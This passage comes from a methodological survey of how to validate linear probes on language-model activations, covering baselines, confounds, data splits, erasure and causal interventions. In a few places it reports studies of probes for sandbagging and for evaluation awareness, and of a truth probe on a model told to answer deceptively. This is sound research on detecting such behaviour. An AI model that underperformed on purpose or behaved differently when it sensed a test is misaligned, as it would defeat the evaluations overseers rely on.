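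Other methods can also give misleading results on random networks. A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few items in a large dictionary. Researchers hope each item will correspond to a recognisable concept, and often test this by having a language model describe when an item is active, then checking how well the description identifies those cases. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained these autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. The autoencoders for trained and randomised models got similar scores in many settings, especially for the larger models.

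A further control shows that the scores depended on each word having a consistent vector. When Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's vector, so that the same word had a different vector each time it appeared, scores fell to about chance. In the randomised models, many dictionary items were active only on one word or a handful of words. Such items score highly because they are easy to describe, but finding them doesn't require a trained model. In the trained models, items in later layers responded to a wider range of words. The standard scores did not capture this difference, so Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using randomised baselines and measures of how abstract the items are.

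A random baseline that keeps the trained word vectors tests what the later layers add to them, while one that randomises everything tests what the architecture can do with text alone. A paper that reports a random baseline should specify which kind it used.

### A classifier that sees only the prompt

A more direct check is to train a classifier on features of the prompt alone, such as its words and length, and count only the accuracy the probe adds beyond the classifier's. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies this check to claims that a probe can predict from a model's activations whether the model is about to answer a question correctly, refuse, or confabulate (give a wrong answer with confidence). The probe reads the activation at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

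Kazei compares probes with four text baselines on 784 factual questions. The baselines range from simple word frequencies to one that also uses each question's subject and expected difficulty, and the probe gets credit only for its margin over the strongest. For example, when predicting whether a question concerns events after the model's training data ends, the probe on Qwen3-1.7B scored 98.2%, but a text classifier reached 95.2%, largely because most of the recent questions name a year.

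When predicting correct answers on the same model, the probe beat the best baseline by 2.4 points over all questions but was 2.5 points worse on obscure questions about earlier events. Both differences were within the variation between test splits. When predicting refusal or confabulation, the probe beat the baseline by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. The margin for Llama 3.2 3B was 2.2 points, again within the variation between splits. A probe for correctness can also clearly beat the baseline, as the Llama probe did by 24.9 points on a separate set of questions called PopQA.

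Kazei compares the probe's best score across 29 layers with the best score from only four baseline classifiers. Having more scores to choose from gives the probe a slight advantage even if the activations add nothing. A check with shuffled labels confirmed that margins of about one point over the baseline should not count as evidence.

A probe can also beat text baselines by a large margin just by detecting the model's next word. When Kazei translated the Qwen refusal probe into scores for output tokens, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". Nearly all of that model's refusals begin "As of my knowledge cutoff". The activation did contain information that the text baselines missed, but that information may have been the next word rather than any broader awareness of what the model doesn't know.

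Researchers can also remove suspicious cues from the text. Boxo and colleagues (2025) found that AUROC dropped when they removed textual evidence. This suggests that the original score relied partly on the wording. But removing text also changes what the model reads, so some of the drop may reflect a real change in the model's internal representations.

### Which baseline for which objection

| The reviewer suspects that | Comparison | What it leaves open |
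|---|---|---|
| The probe learned the task by itself | Arbitrary labels that follow the words, or description length | Whether training put the information there |
| The procedure would find something in noise | Shuffled labels | How much the probe can memorise |
| Any network of this design would do | The same architecture with random weights | What exactly the trained network adds |
| The prompt gives the answer away | A classifier on features of the text | Cues that its features miss |

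The last comparison suits some claims better than others. In the invented study, the text names both teams, so a classifier that compares the two names would score 100% and beat the probe. This wouldn't be evidence against the model, because the model also has to get the answer from the text. The comparison is more useful when the label describes the model's own behaviour, such as whether it refuses, or when the classifier is given only cues that shouldn't matter, such as the cities.

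The choice of features can decide how well the baseline does. Suppose every prompt names two cities, and a linear classifier gets only the number of times each city appears. It adds up one weight for each city named, so "Oslo, Oslo" and "Lima, Lima" together always get the same total as two prompts with "Oslo, Lima". No set of weights can therefore separate matching cities from different ones, and researchers could be reassured by the baseline's low accuracy. With one more feature, the number of *different* cities in the prompt, the classifier can separate them perfectly. On the staff list that gives each team its own office, this feature also reveals the "same team" label.

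A probe that detects matching cities could pass the other three comparisons in the table. It doesn't need to memorise anything, it would fail on shuffled labels as a team probe would, and comparing two cities may well require a trained network. Even a probe that detects matching teams could pass all four comparisons without the model using that information to answer.

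## Is the probe reading the property or something that varies with it?

In the invented study, a probe predicts with 96% accuracy whether Ana and Ben work for the same team. Even if that score beats every baseline in the previous section, a reviewer can suspect that the probe detects whether their cities match instead. City would then be a *confound*, an attribute other than the target that varies with it in the data.

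Suppose the researchers generated 2,000 prompts from a staff list on which most teams, but not all, sit together in one city:

| | Same city | Different cities |
|---|---|---|
| Same team | 900 | 100 |
| Different teams | 100 | 900 |

A probe that detects only whether the cities match is right on 1,800 of these prompts, or 90%. It scores 0% on the other 200, where the fields conflict. If the researchers cross the two fields evenly, with 500 prompts in each cell, it scores 50%. A probe that detects only whether the teams match scores 100% in all three cases.

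A probe that used only the city couldn't reach the study's 96% accuracy, but a probe could reach it with poor accuracy on the conflicting prompts. Overall accuracy is 0.9 times the accuracy on the agreeing prompts plus 0.1 times the accuracy on the conflicting ones. A probe that gets all the agreeing prompts right therefore needs only 60% on the conflicting prompts to reach 96%, and guessing would give it 50%. Another probe could score 96% on both kinds. To distinguish these cases, the researchers need to report accuracy on the 200 conflicting prompts separately.

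### Four ways to give away the label

In a template, the easiest confound to see is a second field whose value matches across examples whenever the target's does. Real-world facts have the same problem. The preprint *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes for numbers attached to people and places, and found that a probe for one year in a person's life also tracked that person's other years. Researchers can't reassign the dates in a historical figure's life to break this correlation, as they can with made-up people in a template.

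Researchers can also leak the label when they split the data. If Ana and Ben appear together in both the training and the test prompts, the probe can label the new prompts correctly by memorising that these two names go with "Yes".

Wording is a third thing a probe may read instead of the property. *False Sense of Security* (2025), a preprint on probes that detect malicious requests, found that these probes mainly learn instruction-like phrasing and trigger words. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, Boxo and colleagues trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it in their output. On these models, probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.89 on ordinary transcripts that could mention the behaviour. Probes for bias had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.74.

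Finally, researchers often take each class from a different dataset, and datasets differ in topic, length, layout and vocabulary. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), a preprint, notes that exam boards set different essay topics for different proficiency levels, so a probe can predict a learner's level from the topic. It tests for this by leaving one collection of essays out of training and testing the probe on it, and finds that the probes fail to generalize.

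### Equal accuracy, different contents

A confound can affect a probe's score without costing it any accuracy. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, a single-author preprint, gives a short proof. Let T be the target, for example whether a restaurant review praises the service, and N a *nuisance*, whether it praises the food. Both are 0 or 1. Compare the score T with the score T + aN, where a lies between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, the mixed score takes these values:

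| | Good service (T = 1) | Bad service (T = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Good food (N = 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad food (N = 0) | 1 | 0 |

Every review with good service scores at least 1, and every review with bad service scores at most 0.5. The mixed score therefore ranks all the positives above all the negatives, so its AUROC is 1, the same as T alone. But if the reviewer had liked the food less, the "service" score would have dropped by 0.5, half the distance between the two classes.

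To test how much this matters in practice, Klein trained probes on activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B in four settings. The first used CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, with service as the target and food as the nuisance. In the second, probes distinguished surgeons from nurses in short biographies, with gender as the nuisance. In the other two, probes predicted negative sentiment in Amazon reviews, with negation words as the nuisance in one and first-person words in the other. Klein resampled the training data so that target and nuisance agreed in 90% of examples, and fitted 70 linear probes per setting, varying the layer and the fitting method.

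Klein then ran the probes on test texts edited to change only the nuisance, and measured how far each probe's score moved as a share of the gap between the classes. People had written the CEBaB edits, and a language model wrote the others. That model and a second one judged all the edits, and Klein used only those that both accepted.

For Qwen on CEBaB, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.966, and nine others were statistically equivalent to it within a margin of 0.01. When only the food sentiment changed, their "service" scores moved by 0.54 to 0.83 of the class gap. The scores of equivalent Gemma probes moved by 0.25 to 0.63. In the biographies, changing the subject's gender moved the occupation scores of equivalent Qwen probes by 0.09 to 0.42. The shifts were smallest for negation, at 0.03 to 0.12. Choosing a more accurate probe did not reliably reduce sensitivity to the nuisance, since the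 rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

The probes relied on the nuisance feature mostly because of their training data. First-person words are about equally common in positive and negative Amazon reviews, while negation is about twice as common in negative ones. Yet when Klein made each feature agree with sentiment 90% of the time in the training data, probes relied more on first person than on negation. When the training data had no such correlation, the net shift nearly disappeared in three settings and shrank in CEBaB.

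The exact CEBaB figures are uncertain because the judges accepted only 86 of the 210 food edits and often disagreed with each other. Across all 210 edits, the scores of near-best Qwen probes moved even further, but some of those edits may have changed the service sentiment too. The differences between probes are more certain because Klein tested every probe on the same edits.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use the nuisance even when the target is easy to read. The proof is for a probe that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if trained long enough on separable data. The proof assumes ideal conditions: the target and the nuisance occupy separate coordinates of the activation, and the target's coordinates alone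 give 100% accuracy. If the nuisance also predicts the label among the examples nearest the boundary, making the boundary depend partly on the nuisance moves it further from those examples. The probe therefore uses the nuisance even though this can't improve its accuracy.

### Benchmark questions and chat requests

Some researchers use probes to study *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. They usually take the tests from benchmarks, many of which are multiple choice, and the ordinary requests from chat logs, so a probe can separate the two by layout alone.

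Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied context (test or chat) and format (benchmark or casual) independently. She had a language model rewrite chat requests as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark, as tests in a casual format. She then trained two kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and chat requests, matched for length, and the paired probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of prompts each probe labelled as tests at layer 24.

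| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue lines from MuTual | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat requests | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe misclassified 94.5% of the reformatted requests, which is the kind of failure the format objection predicts. Formal language doesn't explain the result, because the probe labelled almost no chat requests as tests when Devbunova rewrote them in an academic tone without the benchmark layout. Some early rewrites contained filled-in answers. Removing these raised the error from between 55% and 70% to about 94%, so the earlier figures had understated the effect.

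The success of the paired probe is harder to interpret. Devbunova takes it as a sign that the probe can learn context once format no longer predicts the label. But each of the four cells still has its own source, so the probe could learn to label MuTual lines as tests and text in the rewriting model's style as ordinary use. It would then score well on a random test split from the same sources. MuTual lines are also shorter than the other prompts, and the first line of a dialogue contains little to suggest a test. So the study gives strong evidence, for one model, that the standard probe reads layout, but much weaker evidence that the paired probe reads context.

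In the preprint *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) reports that surface form largely predicts the split used to score these probes. A direction built to carry no information about evaluation still recovered much of each published score.

### When the dataset is the label

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one meant to require deductive reasoning, one inductive and one abductive (choosing the best explanation). Each type of reasoning came from only one benchmark, so the labels "deductive" and "from LogiQA" applied to the same questions. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, and a probe for the source benchmark also scored 100%.

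In a preprint, Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the whole separation. They fitted a regression that predicts each activation from its source, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They then subtracted the prediction from each activation and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe was about 33.5% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

This test can't support the conclusion. Subtracting what the source predicts removes each benchmark's average activation. Since each benchmark contains only one type of reasoning, this also removes each type's average. A logistic probe has nothing to fit when all the class averages are the same, so its accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the original separation had been entirely about reasoning. In their limitations section, Sahoo and colleagues concede that the procedure may remove real signal,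 and they leave a milder version that omits the source for future work.

Sahoo and colleagues' data establish that a probe trained on three benchmarks, each with its own label, can't show that a model represents types of reasoning. The separation could come from reasoning, layout, vocabulary or subject matter, and reanalyzing the same prompts can't determine which. They recommend building benchmarks in which all three types of reasoning share a format.

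### Crossing the fields

Researchers can answer this objection most directly by collecting prompts in which the target property and the confound vary independently. This is easy in a template study, where they can assign cities at random, retrain the probe, and see whether its accuracy stays near 96% or falls towards 50%.

The same remedy works outside probing. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, a preprint, audited a benchmark that measures how often a model gives in when a user objects. The benchmark compares objections raised before the model answers with objections raised afterwards, and the difference is attributed to timing. But at the two weakest levels of pressure, only the early objection names an alternative answer. Gupta and colleagues wrote a late objection that also names one. When both objections named an answer, the timing effect reversed in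 three of the five combinations of model and task format that they tested.

Crossing becomes harder as the number of confounds grows. A full crossing of a yes-or-no target with k yes-or-no confounds has 2^(k+1) cells, so four confounds require 32. In natural text, some cells may be nearly empty. Filling them means writing or editing examples, which can introduce new cues, a problem with Devbunova's rewritten requests.

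Researchers can also use matched pairs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a preprint, builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair pose the same task, but one presents it as a request for help and the other as a test. This controls for topic, length and style, but not for the wording that distinguishes the two prompts, so the probe may still respond to an explicit mention of a benchmark.

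Crossed training data don't guarantee that a probe reads only the intended property either. On CEBaB, even after decorrelated training, a single edit to what a review said about the food typically moved Qwen's "service" score by a quarter of the class gap, though the shifts partly cancelled out when averaged. Klein found that the directions for good service and good food in the activations overlap, with a cosine between 0.65 and 0.83 (0 means unrelated and 1 identical). A probe that follows one direction will therefore pick up some of the other. Balancing the data can't remove this overlap, because it is in the model's activations.

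### Testing on conflicts

A conflict set contains only prompts in which the target and the confound disagree, such as prompts about teammates in different cities. It takes less work than a full crossing because researchers can test their existing probe on new prompts. It also makes the error easy to see, since a probe that reads only the city gets every prompt wrong.

Kumar and colleagues turn this into a *spuriousness score*:

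|1 − (accuracy on conflicts ÷ accuracy of a clean probe on the same conflicts)|.

The researchers train the clean probe on examples in which the confound has a single value. In the invented study, they could use only pairs from the same city, so that city can't help the probe. If the clean probe scored 96% on the conflicts and the original probe 60%, the spuriousness score would be 1 − 60/96, or about 0.38. A score of 0 means no measured reliance on the confound.

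The drawback is that conflicts become rarer as the confound gets stronger. The invented study has 200 conflicts, so an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. If every team is in its own city, there are no conflicts, and the researchers have to write some.

A good result on conflicts also doesn't prove that a probe reads the property. A probe that had learned the confound backwards, outputting "Yes" when the cities differ, would score 100% on them, so the test must also include ordinary prompts. A small dependence on the confound can also go unnoticed. In the noise-free example of T + 0.5N, a conflicting review with good service scores 1 and one with bad service scores 0.5, so the mixed score still ranks the conflicts perfectly. Researchers can detect the dependence by comparing reviews that agree on the service but differ on the food, or by editing only the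 part of a review about the food.

Conflict sets are more useful for choosing between probes. Klein picked the probe with the highest AUROC on conflicts in a development set, then compared it on test data with the probe chosen by ordinary AUROC. The table shows how far a nuisance edit moved each probe's score on Qwen, as a share of the class gap. In the last column, the candidates also included probes from which Klein had erased the nuisance.

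| Setting | Chosen by ordinary AUROC | Chosen by conflicts | Chosen by conflicts, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Occupation / gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Sentiment / first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Sentiment / negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Ordinary AUROC fell by an average of at most 0.012. That drop is small, but the "service" score still moves by a third of the class gap when the food changes, so it isn't a clean measure of service.

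### Splitting by entity

When a dataset repeats people, places or questions, researchers assign each entity, with all its prompts, to either training or test. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a preprint on detecting hallucinations, compared this method with splitting questions at random, using a dataset with several questions about each scientist. On Llama, a small neural-network probe scored 0.765 with the split by scientist and 0.904 with the random split. Its score rose from 0.681 to 0.867 on Mistral and from 0.713 to 0.863 on Qwen. A different detection method gained at most 0.03 from the random split. The two protocols also differed in how they held out test data, which may explain part of the neural probe's gain.

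A leak between training and test data can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), another preprint, uses questions that come in two nearly identical versions with opposite labels. When a random split put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe at layer 8 scored 24.4%, far below chance. It had probably learned the first version's label and applied it to the near-copy. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split gave 56%, so a researcher who used the leaky scores to choose layers would have been relying on an artefact of the split.

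Leaks between training and test data are easy to miss in published code. *PRISM* (2026), a preprint, audits a test-awareness probe whose released code can add the same example to the data twice. In the audit's rebuilt split, 194 of the 685 positive test examples also appeared word for word in training. The rebuilt split's sizes don't exactly match the original's, so the overlap in the published evaluation may differ.

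Overlap between training and test data sometimes has little effect on the main result. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), a preprint, trains probes to predict how likely each hidden state of a random process is, given the sequence so far. Neighbouring positions have similar answers, so splitting positions at random makes the test too easy. The median R², where 1 is perfect prediction, was 0.986 with a random split and 0.976 on sequences left out of the probe's training. The main finding held, but for one family of processes the stricter tests showed a decline that the random split did not.

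Researchers can sometimes answer the objection without a new train-test split, by comparing accuracy on test items that overlap with the training data and items that don't. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), a preprint on whether models can match names across writing systems, reports that many of its non-matching test pairs reused a name from the training data. Accuracy on those pairs was 99.1% with Marathi prompts and 100% with English ones. On pairs without a reused name, it was 100% in both languages, so there is no sign that the repeated names helped.

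Splitting by entity leaves less usable data, particularly when each prompt contains two entities. A hundred employees make 4,950 pairs. If 80 employees go to training and 20 to test, 3,160 pairs fall entirely in training and 190 entirely in test. The researchers have to discard the other 1,600, which mix the two groups. The split also doesn't solve the city problem, because the test employees come from the same staff list and share cities with their teammates too.

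### Erasing the confound

Researchers can try to remove the confound from the activations instead of changing the prompts. In a common method, null-space projection, they train a probe for the confound, delete the direction it found, and repeat until no linear probe can recover the confound.

Erasure depends on a probe, which can confuse the target with the confound like any other probe. Kumar and colleagues tested the method on classifiers they had trained not to use the confound, so erasing the confound should have left accuracy unchanged. On a synthetic task, accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%), and it fell faster when target and confound were more strongly correlated. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation as the confound, accuracy also fell to chance at every level of correlation above zero. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because the synthetic-task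 classifier came to rely more on the confound during the first rounds of erasure. A fall in accuracy after erasure is therefore poor evidence that a classifier had been using the erased attribute.

Klein's erased probes did better, probably because of how Klein estimated the direction to delete. Klein compared reviews with good and bad food separately for good and bad service, so differences in service can't affect the estimated food direction. With settings chosen on development data, erasure cut the effect of gender edits on Qwen's occupation score from 0.22 to 0.07 of the class gap, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The method needs labels for the nuisance and examples of both nuisance values in each class. Sahoo and colleagues lacked such examples because each type of reasoning came from only one source, and their subtraction deleted the target along with the confound.

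### Conditional and encoding probes

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, leave the activations alone and give the confound to the probe. They train one probe on a baseline B, such as the identity of the word, and another on B together with the activation **a**. The result is the difference in performance:

Perf(B, **a**) − Perf(B).

Studies usually compare a probe on a layer with a probe on a baseline, such as the words alone, which can mislead. Suppose a layer encodes parts of speech only for ambiguous words such as "run". A probe on that layer would do worse than a probe on the words alone, although the layer adds exactly the information that the words lack. Conditional probing can detect this contribution because it gives the probe both the baseline and the layer.

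Conditional probing also confirms something Hewitt and Liang suspected from the control tasks in the previous section, that differences in how easily word identity can be read were distorting comparisons between ELMo's layers. In the usual comparison, the first layer beats the baseline by 0.20 bits on parts of speech and the second by 0.16. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20, which cuts the gap between the layers by about half. In RoBERTa, a later model similar to BERT, part-of-speech information that the input layer lacks also persists into deeper layers than the usual comparison suggests. Results for named entities and sentiment did not change.

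In the invented study, B would be a single number that encodes whether the cities match. If a probe gets 90% accuracy from B alone and 96% from B with the activation, the activation adds six percentage points. A linear probe can't compute whether the cities match from their names, so using the two names as B would miss the confound. The method requires only one more probe and a column of labels, but it doesn't help when the data are perfectly confounded, because B alone then gives 100% and the difference is zero whatever the model represents.

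In the preprint *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual direction of probing. Their *encoding probe* predicts the activations from a set of named features, and they measure how much worse the prediction gets when they remove one. If grammatical category is decodable only because it correlates with particular words, removing it should not make the prediction worse as long as those words remain among the features.

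In BERT and two speech models, removing either the grammatical or the lexical features made the prediction worse, and the lexical features mattered more. So word identity did not account for everything the grammatical features explained. The method can also qualify the result of a successful ordinary probe. In the top layers of a speech model fine-tuned to recognise speakers, a probe could identify speech sounds better than the baseline, but the sounds explained almost none of the variation in the activations.

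Shen and colleagues caution that rankings of features depend partly on how many numbers represent each one. Their lexical features have an advantage over a few grammatical labels because each is a dense word vector. The encoding probe also shows only what varies with the activations, not what the model does with it.

### Confounds that nobody has named

All of these answers require researchers to identify a possible confound in advance. For example, they can cross teams with cities only if they have already considered that city might matter. Conflict sets, erasure and conditional probing need a label for the confound on each prompt, an encoding probe needs the confound as a feature, and a split by entity requires deciding what counts as an entity. Klein tested one nuisance variable at a time and notes that a probe's sensitivity to any others remains unknown.

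Templates partly solve this problem because researchers control every slot. If they fill name, city and floor at random, independently of the team, none of those fields can predict the answer, including any that nobody suspected. But random filling can't break a link that the template itself creates. When Ana and Ben both work for "the design team", the word "design" appears twice, and when their teams differ, no team name is repeated. Being on the same team therefore always coincides with having the same word in the team slot, however the researchers fill the other slots. To separate the two, they would have to anticipate the problem and include teams with two names, such as "HR" and "human resources".

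A reviewer who names a new confound has found a real gap in the evidence, which the researchers can fill by testing that confound. If the reviewer says only that some confound may remain, that is also true, but no experiment could rule out every possible confound. The researchers can respond by stating what they controlled for, as in "a linear probe predicts whether the teams match when city, floor and name vary independently". Anyone who thinks of another confound can then see whether the researchers tested it.

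## Does the model use the information that a probe can read?

Suppose the researchers in the invented study fill in city, floor and name at random, and the probe still predicts from layer 8 whether Ana and Ben share a team. The model's answer still might not depend on the information that the probe reads. Researchers fit a probe after the model is trained, so the model's own layers don't necessarily use the direction that the probe found.

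For example, the activation might contain two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are both 1 when the teams match and 0 when they don't. If the later layers compute the answer from x₂ alone, a probe that reads x₁ is right every time, but setting x₁ to zero changes no answers.

A linear probe can also fail on an activation that the model uses. At layer 3, for example, the activation might hold both team names before the model has compared them. A probe for whether the names match would fail, because no weighted sum of the two names can show this. But the model's answer depends on those names, so replacing the activation can reverse the answer.

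### Properties that a task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task for which a given property was useless, then probed for that property. The networks turned each of two sentences into a vector and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In one version, the researchers kept only past-tense pairs, so tense could not help the networks choose an answer.

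Probes for tense did almost equally well whether the networks were trained on past-tense pairs or on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. For one type of network, probe accuracy was 82.8% with past-tense pairs and 82.9% with mixed tenses. The automatic sorting by tense agreed with reference labels only about 89% of the time, so the past-tense set probably included some sentences in other tenses.

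Much of the information about tense came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same type of network from random word vectors, using the full training set, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The original networks seem to have mostly kept the tense information already in their word vectors, since training didn't push them to remove it. Tense is of some use in predicting text, so this result doesn't apply directly to language models trained on that task. But a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether a network computes information for its task or merely passes it along.

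### Removing a property

*Amnesic probing* tests whether a model uses a property by removing that property from the model's representations. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied null-space projection to BERT's final layer, this time to erase the property itself rather than a confound. They then measured how well BERT predicted words, and repeated the test after deleting the same number of random directions instead.

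| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe found the starts of phrases well, but BERT predicted words just as accurately without that information. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt BERT's predictions, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

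The phrase result applies only to the final layer and to sentences with no words hidden, where BERT mostly had to repeat a word it could see. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered BERT's score by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 for removing random directions. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

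### Counting objects in images

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a probe could read and what a network used. They studied a vision transformer, which treats each patch of an image as a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information for the final answer. They fine-tuned the network to count between one and ten black shapes.

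One experiment ran a network that counts objects in images on an image with two objects and on a copy with one object removed, then copied the remaining object's activation from the two-object run into the one-object run. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though linear probes recovered the count poorly from such activations. In the final layers, probes on object tokens were over 90% accurate, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes on the CLS token also passed 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

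In the second and third results, a probe can clearly decode information where patching has no effect. The middle-layer result is less clear because the probe had to predict the exact count. In a test where three objects became one, patching the remaining object raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. The activation may have carried a cruder signal, such as "there are other objects", and a probe trained to detect that signal might have read it easily. Huang and Chang tested 20 image pairs on one trained network.

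### Counting days between dates

In the preprint *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as how many days lie between March 15 and June 22. The model answered 42% correctly. A linear probe at layer 1 predicted the day of the year with an R² of 0.98, but deleting the probe's directions lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 points, about as much as deleting random directions.

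The researchers also used distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions on the model's output instead of on labels for the property. Deleting the four directions it found reduced accuracy from 42% to zero. In four models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, deleting such directions lowered accuracy by 42 to 51 points, compared with at most 0.3 for random directions. In single-digit addition on Gemma 2 2B, deleting a perfect probe's directions did not lower accuracy, while deleting the four found by the search lowered it by 68 points.

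This result is stronger evidence about the probe than about where the model calculates durations. The search looks for directions that the output depends on, so the damage from deleting them doesn't show what they encode. At layer 1, the dictionary items closest to these directions responded to forms of "to be", not to dates or durations. Deleting the directions also increased the model's loss by 69, enough that the output may have broken down altogether. But the damage was fairly specific, since accuracy dropped over 12 times as much as it did on average for prompts unrelated to calendars.

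Fadnavis and colleagues also emphasise that the probe's directions lie at an angle of 88° to the ones that matter. But in a space with d dimensions, two random sets of k directions have a typical angle of about

arccos √(k/d),

which is 88.3° for k = 2 and d = 2,304. Almost any two small sets of directions would therefore look unrelated. Fadnavis and colleagues acknowledge that a direction at right angles to the important ones can still affect the output by another route, so the deletion experiment is the better evidence on whether the model uses what the probe reads.

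### Truth and spatial reasoning

In another preprint, *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe direction that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B with an AUROC of 0.98. They told the model to answer deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into dictionary items. They ranked the items by how closely they aligned with the probe direction, and again by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 items were in the top 200 of both rankings.

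Deleting 16 dictionary items that ranked highly in both rankings changed 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. Deleting items that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. But deleting the entire probe direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model seems to depend on the direction that the probe reads. The mismatch is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that the dictionary items most aligned with a useful direction need not account for most of its effect.

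In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined BAGEL and Janus-Pro, two models that can both interpret and generate images. Each has one pathway for interpreting images and another for generating them, and both pathways feed the same language model. For each pathway, they computed a direction by subtracting the average visual activation from the average text activation. They then removed that direction while the model solved text-only problems, and compared how much performance fell on spatial and logical tasks.

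Removing BAGEL's generation direction lowered scores on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on logical tasks. In Janus-Pro, the difference was 8 points. BAGEL's generation direction isn't purely spatial, though, because removing it also lowered the score on a set of school maths problems by 53.6 points. Removing BAGEL's understanding direction had no significant selective effect, although a probe that used only this direction reached 73% accuracy.

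### Completeness and selectivity

Researchers usually answer the objection about use by intervening along the probe's direction. If **v** is that direction, scaled to length 1, they can remove it from an activation **a** by computing

**a** − (**a** · **v**)**v**.

Researchers can also make a *counterfactual* intervention, which moves the activation across the probe's boundary so that the probe's output changes from "same team" to "different teams". Either method can leave some of the original information in place or change other information by accident.

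Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both problems with *validation probes*, which are trained on different data from the probes that guide the intervention. *Completeness* is how fully the intervention changes the target property. For a counterfactual intervention on a yes-or-no property, it equals the probability that the validation probe assigns to the new value. For an intervention that removes the property, it is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the probability that the validation probe assigns to either value, so completeness is 1 when both values have a probability of 0.5.

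*Selectivity* is how little the intervention changes a property that it should leave alone:

1 − (change in the validation probe's probabilities ÷ largest possible change).

Suppose the researchers try to change "same team" to "different teams", and a validation probe then gives "different teams" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. If a second probe's probability that the cities match falls from 0.8 to 0.4, that is half the largest possible change, so selectivity is 0.5. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, here 0.64, and is low whenever either score is low.

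Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "The boy with the keys [blank] the door", where it must choose between "lock" and "locks". Each method targeted whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, and was supposed to leave alone the number of the noun just before the blank, "keys". The table gives each method's scores in the final layer at that method's most reliable setting.

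| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection, which removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| AlterRep, a linear counterfactual method | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM, a counterfactual method using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

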